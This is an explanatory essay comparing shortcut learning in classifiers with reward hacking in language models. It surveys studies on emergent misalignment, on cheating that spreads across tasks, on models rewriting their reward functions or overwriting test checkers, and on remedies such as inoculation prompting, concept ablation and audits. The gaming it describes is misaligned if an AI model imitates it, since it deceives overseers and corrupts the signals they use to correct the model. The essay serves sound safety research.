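But the model of a person has a fixed size, whereas translation may get harder as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it represents the world as atoms or physical fields, the translator needs a more complicated rule for which patterns count as a diamond. At some point, simulating a person could be simpler than translating. Christiano, Cotra and Xu admit that this example is not very realistic, but suspect the inner workings of large networks may be hard to translate for messier reasons.

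Penalising computation is somewhat more promising. The human simulator has to infer its answer from the video, while the direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. The penalty favours the direct translator only if the training questions are hard enough for the saved work to matter, and with a very large predictor, even looking up the answer might take a lot of computation.

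Better data would help up to a point. Someone could tamper with the vault deliberately and then label the result, using knowledge an observer would lack. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong, but one that simulated a person who checked for every trick a human could think of would get them right. The second reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understood, and nobody could label those cases.

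All of this is a thought experiment. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for any possible situation in which a training method would fail, so their counterexamples show that a human simulator could arise, but not how likely that is.

### Is the human simulator a shortcut or an exploit?

A rule that reports what a person would believe fits the definition of a shortcut. What a person would believe matches the truth in the training data, and the rule fails when the two differ. If people made no labelling mistakes, all the feedback was correct, as it was for the star-and-moon network.

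The reporter's behavior is also an exploit, because the evaluator approves of its wrong answers. This happens during training if the training labels contain mistakes. Otherwise, it begins when the reporter encounters tampering that people cannot detect, because a person grading its answer would mark "yes" as correct.

If the labels are all correct, the case resembles the version of CoinRun in which a careless programmer rewards reaching the spot by the wall, and the same two definitions classify it differently, one as goal misgeneralization and the other as misspecification. It would also be a shortcut that depends on a model of the evaluator, because the reporter would have learned to represent the labeller.

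The labels used to train a reward model usually record what people approved of. Reward models' bias toward long answers arose partly because they predicted people's preferences badly. But a reward model that predicted those preferences perfectly would still give high scores to wrong answers that convince people.

The reporter only answers questions and cannot move the diamond or touch the camera. But the system chooses its plans by how good they look, and if it relies on a human simulator, a plan with undetectable tampering looks as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. The search for plans can then exploit what the reporter learned as a shortcut. Photographs of huskies in the snow would expose a wolf classifier because anyone can label a husky. To expose a human simulator, whoever writes the test must know something the simulated person would not, such as where the diamond really is.

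## Do shortcuts and exploits spread to new situations in the same way?

Many people expect exploits to spread to new situations more than shortcuts do. Few would expect a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow to start cheating at other tasks, since its shortcut is tied to that cue. But Wang and colleagues write that training on apparently harmless exploits can teach a model a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. The model could then form a habit of satisfying the evaluator on other tasks too.

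A failure can spread in at least two ways. The system may respond to the same cue in a new task, or it may do something new, such as using a loophole it never encountered in training. Only the second would suggest that the system has learned a general habit.

### Cues that survive retraining

Developers usually build an image classifier by taking a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for the specific task. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, asked whether the network's old shortcuts survive fine-tuning.

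They begin with a simple linear classifier, which multiplies an input x by a list of weights w. Each step of fine-tuning changes w by a multiple of

(σ(w·x_i) − y_i) x_i

where σ turns the score into a probability and y_i is the label. Every change is therefore a multiple of some input in the new dataset. If the old cue never appears there, no step changes the weight on it, and the classifier stays as sensitive to the cue as before.

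To test real networks, the researchers put a yellow square on some of the dog photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. They trained a network on the altered dataset, then fine-tuned it on several other datasets, none of which contained the square. The resulting networks misclassified new images with an added square more often than networks whose original training data had no squares. The effect was smaller when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network instead of only its last layer. Surprisingly, it did not clearly depend on how many dog photographs had the square.

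Natural cues also survived fine-tuning. In one experiment, a network learned to tell dogs from cats from photographs where people appeared with every dog and no cat. After fine-tuning on photographs without people, the network's answers still depended on whether a person was present. Networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet respond to yellow circles, which help predict the class "tennis ball". They still did so after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with no such class, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

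A network can therefore carry a shortcut from one task to another. But the cue stayed the same in all these experiments, and Salman and colleagues did not test whether the networks had become quicker to pick up other cues. An image classifier can also only name a class, so it would have few ways to show a broader tendency if it had one.

### Incidental traits in language models

A language model can pick up a slant from fine-tuning data on one subject and show it on others. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on a fixed dataset of 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70 percent of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The training involved no reward that the model could exploit. They then asked the model about healthcare, immigration, gun control and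 similar subjects. The probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 0.336 before fine-tuning to 0.473 afterwards.

Their explanation is that a language model can write in many voices, or personas. If p stands for a persona, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) P(p | x)

When the training examples share a persona, fine-tuning makes that persona more likely for every prompt, including prompts on subjects that the dataset doesn't cover.

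Gilligan-Lee and colleagues apply this to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad output, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers about unrelated things. They call it shortcut learning because the malicious persona merely accompanied the coding task in the data. As support, they cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which the same flawed code had no such effect when the dataset presented it as teaching material.

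How often misbehavior spreads to new situations depends heavily on which answers are counted. After Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on flawed code, 59.1 percent of its answers to general questions counted as misaligned, but only 4.0 percent did once they excluded incoherent answers. Both figures fell to zero when they prevented training from changing the network along one direction at each place it adjusted. The model still learned the coding task almost as well, so the unwanted persona seems separable from the task.

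Calling the political slant a shortcut stretches the term. Grass is a feature of the input that a classifier uses to make a prediction, whereas the slant is a trait of the text that the model learned to write. Still, in both cases the training data linked two things that the designers did not want linked. If the slant counts as a language model's version of a dataset shortcut, then such a shortcut can spread well beyond the subject the model learned it from.

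### From one exploit to another

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle to test whether cheating spreads. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a program in another file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass the check by changing the target or making the checker approve everything.

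When they trained eight models on this puzzle with rewards alone, only two learned to cheat. They then tried fine-tuning the other models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reward training. About 1.2 percent of those solutions contained cheating, which was enough to make one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheat on over 96 percent of puzzles by the end of training.

The researchers next gave three of the models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and let them see some of the tests. After the puzzle training, the share of cheating solutions among those that passed the visible tests rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4 to 41 percent for a version specialised in code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had overwritten the checker on the puzzle, but on HumanEval the models copied expected answers from the tests into their programs. The equivalent for a dataset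 shortcut would be a network that learned to rely on yellow squares and then began to rely on red triangles. Penalising cheating during the puzzle training reduced the 38 percent to as little as 15 percent, which suggests that the increase came from learning to cheat and not just from practice with puzzles.

Khalifa and colleagues kept the puzzle format in their new problems, however, so some of the models' behaviour may have been a response to the familiar format. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that exploits also spread between less similar tasks. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

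How far exploits spread also depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned models on one set of exploits and tested them on others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used the unfamiliar exploits more often, whether or not anyone asked them to. Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack, so they had apparently learned how to hack without much inclination to do it unasked.

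In a more ambitious experiment, Denison and colleagues took models through a series of tasks that began with sycophancy and allowed steadily more serious cheating. In the final task, which was never used for training, a model could rewrite its own reward function, and the researchers reported that some models did. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) repeated the series with GPT-4o-mini in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. On each task they sampled answers, kept the ones with high rewards, and fine-tuned the model on those before moving to the next task.

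With this standard method, GPT-4o-mini never tampered with its reward function. Two of the three runs ended early because too little of the cheating had carried over to later tasks. McKee-Reid and colleagues then changed how they collected the training answers, letting the model see its score, reflect and try again. With this change, the model tampered in two of three runs, though very rarely. The experiments were small, and GPT-4o-mini had been trained for honesty and harmlessness, while the original models had been trained only to be helpful. Models can evidently go from flattery to tampering, but these results are weak evidence that they commonly do.

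Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a wider range of situations when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Five of their eight settings did not involve code. In one, a customer service agent could improve its ratings by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. Gaming rose by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The models' reward training had included mathematics and code, so gaming seems to have spread beyond the subjects of the training, but more weakly. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some models were too weak before reinforcement learning to carry out the more complicated exploits.

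### Does cheating lead to wider misconduct?

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack the company's own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Outsiders don't have those environments or models, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models.

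The researchers used programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 invented documents that described the loopholes. For comparison, they gave models the same reward training with the loopholes closed.

All four models learned to cheat in most runs of the prompted version. With the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Misconduct beyond cheating was much less consistent. The Olmo models that were given the documents and learned to cheat misbehaved in 5.7 to 12.8 percent of cases, averaged over several tests. Most of the increase came from one test on the treatment of a colleague.

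The comparison runs make even these figures hard to interpret. The smaller Olmo model also drifted towards misconduct when it had no loopholes to use. Reading the documents raised the misconduct rate in two of the four models before reward training began. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat, but its misconduct rate fell.

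*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a clearer effect, with four or five training runs in each condition. Learning to cheat increased misconduct, but the increase was smaller when the researchers closed the loopholes or used inoculation prompting, which means openly asking the model to cheat during training.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found almost no misconduct beyond cheating on tasks. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding tasks and let them find the loopholes themselves. The models learned inventive ways to cheat. GPT-OSS-120b, for instance, replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in environments quite unlike those used for training. But their misconduct rates were about zero on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except for one test that Kimi K2.5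 sometimes failed both before and after training.

Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward, because such a drive should have led them to cheat more wherever there was something to gain, and it didn't. In one maze task, a model could have searched the computer for the file that calculated its reward. It seldom looked, but it exploited the file when it did find it. Yudelson and Ivanov admit that longer or better training might have produced something more general.

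A reader's comment under their post mentions several other attempts to produce wider misconduct this way, all of which failed and were not published. If that is right, the published successes make it seem easier than it is. Cheating seems to spread quite reliably to similar opportunities to cheat, but its spread to general misconduct varies with the model and with training details that nobody yet understands well.

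### Honest answers that teach gaming

A model can learn to game tests without a faulty reward. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under an instruction to pass the tests. Azarbal and colleagues then trained it on only the honest solutions, with that instruction removed, and it gamed more tests than before.

Their most informative control used the same honest solutions but left the instruction in place. After that training, the model gamed fewer tests than before, so the solutions alone cannot explain the increase. Training with the instruction removed also made GPT-4o game more tests, even though GPT-4o-mini had written the solutions. GPT-4.1 gamed fewer tests after this training, but still more than it did after training with the instruction left in. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers have not tried training on the answers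 without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning caused the increase.

This looks much like the slanted financial advice. The honest solutions came with a preoccupation with tests, much as the advice came with a political slant, and fine-tuning taught the model both the solutions and the preoccupation. The cause is closer to a dataset shortcut than to the Lego agent's faulty reward, but the behavior that spreads to new problems is cheating.

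### Cheating learned from teammates

A model can also start to cheat without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one incorrect visible test that every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to special-case the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone.

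Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their members' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The model's parameters were the same throughout.

Agents may have taken the label as permission, or the teammate's code may have shown them how to pass, and there is evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent, although the code shown was identical. Telling lone agents that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such sentence. But most agents still copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, which suggests that seeing the code also mattered.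 Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

The agents' habit of cheating depended on what was in the conversation and mostly disappeared when that content was gone. On a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread between neighbours on one problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the next.

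McKee-Reid and colleagues found something similar with a single model. GPT-4o-mini never falsified a particular checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2 percent of conversations where it could see its score and try again. For more capable models, the rate was as high as 97 percent.

A classifier with a fixed dataset has no counterpart to this. It receives one picture at a time, with no record of what other classifiers answered or whether anyone approved. But a language model that sorts pictures or documents could be given such a record, and might well copy another model's reliance on a cue. The difference may therefore have more to do with the ability to learn from a conversation than with exploits.

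### Is it the failure or the model?

Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from image classifiers, while nearly all the evidence on exploits comes from large language models. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about tests, cheating and dishonest people, so learning one kind of cheating may make other kinds more likely. A network trained only on labelled photographs has no comparable associations between kinds of cheating. Exploits may therefore appear to spread further than shortcuts because researchers looked for them in models where almost any learned behaviour can spread.

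Yudelson and Ivanov found that the same two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a fixed dataset like the one Betley and colleagues used, but not after reward training had taught them to cheat. If Gilligan-Lee and colleagues are right to call the first case shortcut learning, the shortcut spread further than the exploit, which is the opposite of what people usually expect. The comparison isn't clean, because the two kinds of training used different methods and the fixed dataset consisted of bad behaviour to begin with.

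A better experiment would give copies of one language model the same multiple-choice questions, with a small mark beside one of the answers, and vary only where the mark goes and what the evaluator accepts:

| Version | Position of the mark | Answers that earn a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Always beside the correct answer | The correct one |
| Exploit | Beside a random answer | The correct one and the marked one |
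| Control | Beside a random answer | The correct one |

If the questions are hard, following the mark should be the easiest way to score well in both the shortcut and exploit versions. Training would continue until both models chose a wrong answer equally often when the mark was beside it. They would then behave alike on the original questions, but only the exploit model would have been rewarded for wrong answers.

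The researchers would next test all three models on new subjects with the same mark, questions with an unfamiliar giveaway (such as a note about which wrong answer the grader will accept), and programming tasks with tests the model can edit. If the exploit model used the new loopholes more often than the shortcut model, the type of failure itself would affect how it spreads. If the two used them equally often, and more often than the control, the contrast in the literature would probably be due to the models researchers chose to study.

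Running the same three versions on an image network would show how much the results depend on the type of model. The network would pick one of several pictures, one of which has a yellow square on it. An image network cannot edit a test, so the two types could be compared only on the old mark and on unfamiliar giveaways that both can detect.

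## Do the same remedies work on both?

If shortcuts and exploits have the same cause, a remedy for one should often work on the other. But a shared remedy doesn't prove a shared cause. Paracetamol, for example, lowers a fever whether the patient has flu or an infected tooth. The evidence for a shared cause is stronger if the remedy works by changing the supposed cause and fails when it doesn't change it.

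### Longer games

The usual remedy for a shortcut is more varied training data. Shah, Varma and colleagues demonstrate this in a simple game called Monster Gridworld. An agent moves around a grid, gaining 1 point for each apple and losing 1 each time a monster runs into it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points. If a monster hits an agent with a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

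One agent trained on games of 25 steps and then played games of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in training. In the longer games, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it ate fewer apples. It still ate some, so its behaviour fell between the best policy and a pure preference for shields.

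An agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

All these agents had the same reward function. The longer games helped because they included situations in which getting a needless shield meant getting fewer apples, and the reward was correct there too. The short games contained some of the same information, since they rewarded apples and never shields, but not enough.

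An agent that keeps learning may eventually reach the missing situations by itself. In another game from the same paper, the agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. As it improved, it cleared the trees completely in most copies of the game and received almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave trees alone when few remained. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

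### When the evaluator is wrong everywhere

A little mathematics explains why the same remedy can leave an exploit intact. Let z be 1 if an output shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the reward. In a simple form of reward training, the behaviour becomes more or less common according to its covariance with the reward:

change in average z ≈ η Cov(r, z)

Here η sets the size of the training step. Biologists use a more general version, the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes a trait. If training mixes several kinds of situation, and kind k makes up a share w_k of the total, the change is

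η Σ w_k Cov_k(r, z)

Suppose z means going for a shield instead of an apple. Its covariance with reward is positive when there are monsters and negative when there are none. Longer games add more negative terms. The agent can see whether any monsters are left, so it can also learn to behave differently in the two situations.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the Price equation on a small artificial policy. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the experimenters also gave actions a trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation tracked these changes closely. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, whatever its correlation with reward. The paper also tested the equation on small language models.

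A trait that spreads this way is much like a dataset shortcut. It becomes common because it accompanies quality in the training data, and data in which the two no longer occur together would stop it from spreading.

The agent learns to flip the Lego brick because flipping itself earns the reward, so the covariance between flipping and reward would stay positive wherever a programmer put the bricks. Varying their positions might even teach the agent to flip bricks more reliably.

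Variety can reduce exploitation if the evaluator's mistakes also vary. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, training produced much less exploitation when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. No single easy rule could then earn the reward on every problem, much as a classifier can't rely on grass to identify cows if grass also appears in photographs of horses.

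This remedy works on both for the same reason. Applied to a training signal, it would mean using several verifiers with different blind spots, which are probably harder to find than the photographs of cows on beaches that a dataset would need.

### Can varied training make things worse?

Varying the evaluator's mistakes would not stop a model that could work out what each evaluator accepts. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is the main cause of this reward-seeking, because following the grader earns a high reward under almost any reward function. A strategy that always works covaries positively with reward in every situation, so mixing situations doesn't cancel the covariance.

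*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) aims to make arguments like this quantitative. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 steps, split evenly among the training environments. A trick that works in only one environment takes 200 steps there to learn. The general strategy of working out what the grader rewards takes 2,000 steps to learn, but they can come from any environment. With 10 environments, each gets 1,000 steps, enough to learn every local trick. With 1,000 environments, each gets 10 steps, so the model learns no local tricks, but it can still use all 10,000 steps to learn the general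 strategy.

The framework is mathematical, and Apollo Research report checking it against measurements from several reinforcement learning pipelines. The effect of variety is a prediction that depends on facts about the model, particularly how far reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over to others.

A separate toy model in the blog post *Physics of RL* gives conditions of this kind. It divides attempts at a task into reward-seeking ones, which involve reasoning about reward, and direct ones, which don't. Each approach has its own skill, which improves with use and can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts out more successful and the direct skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it improves much faster than the direct skill.

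With more environments, transfer matters too. Suppose a fraction c of each lesson carries over to every other environment, and that these contributions simply add up. With N similar environments, learning then speeds up by a factor of

1 + (N − 1)c

With 100 environments, the factor is 10.9 if c is 0.1, but about 2 if c is 0.01. So if reward-seeking transfers well and direct skills transfer badly, adding environments helps reward-seeking much more than it helps direct skills.

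In the post's simulations, models that were initially less likely to seek reward needed more environments before reward-seeking took over. The relationship was close to a straight line with both on logarithmic scales. It held when the environments differed from one another, provided reward-seeking was initially more successful on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills. These simulations ran until learning levelled off, whereas the prediction was for a fixed amount of computing.

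The simulations involved no language models and relied on some of what the post calls "strong and unrealistic assumptions". One is that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help a model that does the same task by thinking about reward. A reader also objected that arithmetic generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. This seems right, and varied training should favour useful general skills for the same reason that it favours reward-seeking. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that developers could look for incentives common to all their training distributions and use them to select for nicer traits.

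There is little evidence from real models yet. Reward-seeking grew over the o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues studied, but comparing checkpoints from one run can't show whether variety was responsible. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat their experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This course project tested only one model and didn't compare varied with narrow training either, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has the effect seen in o3.

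If a classifier's labels are correct, a wrong rule can at most tie with the intended one on the training data, however varied the pictures are. But the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, ties with the intended rule on every subject that people understand, so more variety within those subjects would not expose it. The added variety might backfire by favouring the human simulator over wrong rules that fit fewer cases.

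### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Developers can also try telling a language model what they want, but this can fail on both kinds of problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When the new expression was 6 + 2, Gopher first asked "What's 6?", although its prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it had all the values. The model that METR tested cheated just as often after METR asked it not to.

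In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leave the request out when they use the model. Wichers and colleagues (2025) tried this on both problems in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one setting, the training data contained programs written to pass particular tests instead of solving the general problem, and the prompts asked for such programs. In another, the training data for judging the sentiment of reviews contained a spurious cue, and the prompts told the model to use it. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in both settings without much loss of the intended skill. Requests that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training were also more effective when used in training.

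A plausible explanation is that the request leaves training with less to change. Suppose a model special-cases tests 5 percent of the time when nobody asks, and that training raises this to 99 percent. The log-odds then have to rise by

log(0.99/0.01) − log(0.05/0.95) ≈ 7.5

If the request alone raises the rate to 90 percent, the log-odds have to rise by only 2.4. Some of this change will carry over to ordinary prompts, probably less if the total change is smaller.

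The same idea may explain why Azarbal and colleagues' model learned to game tests from honest solutions only when the instruction to pass tests at any cost was missing. The solutions focused on tests more than one would expect from an ordinary prompt, but they were more honest than that instruction called for.

However, Wichers and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning in both settings. The model learned to special-case tests by imitating examples, much as it learned the spurious cue, so the comparison doesn't include an exploit that a model discovered through reinforcement learning.

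*Shallow Beliefs* comes closer, because its models did learn to cheat through rewards. Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misconduct that followed. It could hardly have stopped the cheating during training, since the models were prompted to cheat and rewarded for it. For this kind of exploit, the remedy limits what the model learns from cheating but doesn't fix the flaw that makes cheating possible.

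### Taking a concept away

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy that acts inside the network, called concept ablation fine-tuning. They look for directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to unwanted concepts. If h is the list of numbers at some layer and v is one such direction, scaled to length 1, they replace h during fine-tuning with

h − (h · v)v

This removes the part of h along v, so fine-tuning can't use that concept. They tested the method on three tasks. One was emergent misalignment from flawed code, where misaligned answers became about ten times rarer. The other two were multiple-choice tasks in which a spurious cue accompanied the right answer. None involved an exploit of a reward, so the evidence for the method covers only the dataset side of the comparison. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had a similar success, also with a model learning from a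 fixed dataset.

Ablation might not work on an exploit. It should do the least harm when the unwanted rule depends on a concept that the intended rule doesn't need. For example, recognising a cow doesn't require recognising grass. But an arm that flips a brick presumably relies on the brick's position and orientation, which it would also need to stack the brick properly.

Reward-seeking models may be easier to treat in this way because they represent something the task doesn't require. Anthropic's steering experiment with Claude Fable 5 suggests that such a representation has some effect on behavior, though it doesn't yet provide a remedy.

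### Correcting the evaluator's mistakes

The doctors in the pneumonia project could have relabelled every asthmatic as a patient who died. Moya and colleagues study the equivalent for a verifier, which they call an audit: someone checks an answer that the verifier accepted and records whether it was correct.

They also prove that some outside information of this kind is necessary. Suppose a verifier accepts two answers to a problem, A and B, but only one is right. The training record is the same whichever one is right, so a method that uses only this record and makes B rarer helps if B is wrong and does harm if A is wrong.

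Therefore, no such method, including penalties for moving away from the original policy, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. More rewards from the same verifier don't help. Even someone who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't reliably tell which ones.

The star-and-moon pictures had a similar limitation, since they did not show whether the designers cared about shape or location. In both cases the missing information has to come from outside, but the star-and-moon network needed new pictures, while a policy with a faulty verifier needs new verdicts on answers it is already giving.

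Moya and colleagues use the audits to add a correction to each training step. They prove that, at the current policy, the correction makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely if it is strong enough to overcome the verifier's push towards errors. They then tried it on a language model whose accuracy had been falling while its reward rose. With the correction, accuracy rose and accepted errors became rarer, although they audited only some of the answers.

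Relabelling a dataset is easier in one way than correcting a training signal. A classifier can't produce new patients, so the asthmatics' labels stay corrected once someone has fixed them. But a policy may start exploiting another error in the signal that nobody has audited, so the audits would probably have to continue for as long as the training does.

Audits are the standard remedy for exploits and varied data is the standard remedy for shortcuts, but neither works on the other problem. An audit of the wolf and husky photographs would change nothing, because every label is correct, and moving the bricks would not prevent the Lego flip. This would be odd if the two problems had a single cause.

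### Rewarding the right reasons

A more thorough change to the evaluator is to score how a system reached its answer as well as the answer. Arunkumar and colleagues could do this exactly in their experiment with a security program. Their process reward combines two measures. Precision P is the share of the cited facts that mattered. Recall R is the share of a sufficient set of facts that the explanation cited, using whichever minimal set it covers best. Leaving aside small penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, the reward is

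F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

If three facts settled the decision, an explanation that cites exactly those three gets a reward of 1. Adding five irrelevant facts lowers its precision to 3/8 and its reward to about 0.55. The verifier that the model had exploited by padding gave both explanations the same reward.

Training on the exact reward raised the quality of explanations by an average of 0.140 over two runs, to 0.871, on security programs the model had not seen in training.

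They also tried rewarding only the decision that the explanation stated. Nearly every explanation stated the right one, so the reward reached its maximum almost at once. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all attempts earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from, and quality ended at 0.714. The flaw was already visible before training, when the researchers gave each verifier pairs of explanations and measured how often it preferred the worse one, counting a tie as half a mistake. The outcome-only verifier had an error rate of 50.4 percent, no better than chance.

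A classifier's loss function is also an outcome-only verifier, since it scores only the guesses. The counterpart of a process reward would be to outline the cow in each photograph and penalise the network for relying on anything outside the outline. This could work even if every cow in the collection stood on grass.

So the same remedy is available for both, and it addresses a flaw they share: the score doesn't depend on the reasons for an answer. But the remedy usually takes a lot of work. A computer could list every reason for every decision in the security programs, which is unusual, whereas someone has to outline the cows by hand. The process reward also checks only the facts that an explanation cites, so a model might learn to cite the right facts without having used them to reach its decision.

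### Would the remedy remove a harmless habit too?

We can judge what a shared remedy shows by trying it on something that is neither a shortcut nor an exploit. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, the model later wrote ordinary answers in capitals but used much less Spanish.

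Inoculation prompting seems to work on almost any trait that a prompt can bring out, including harmless ones such as speaking Spanish, so its success on spurious cues and special-cased programs shows only that the model learned both from its training data. Concept ablation would be similarly weak evidence that the two are the same phenomenon, even if someone made it work on exploits, because it can in principle remove any concept that has its own direction.

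Varied training data reduces reliance on a dataset shortcut when the cue stops predicting the label, and it reduces exploits when the verifier's mistakes stop following a single pattern. It fails on both when one easy rule still scores well on all the data. This supports the idea that training selects shortcuts and exploits in a similar way, but it doesn't show that they have the same cause, because varied data can only help if the evaluator scores the new cases correctly.

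A developer could use that difference to diagnose an unwanted habit. If the habit disappears after training on new situations with the same evaluator, the data were probably too narrow. If it disappears only after someone corrects the scores on situations already in the training data, the feedback was wrong.
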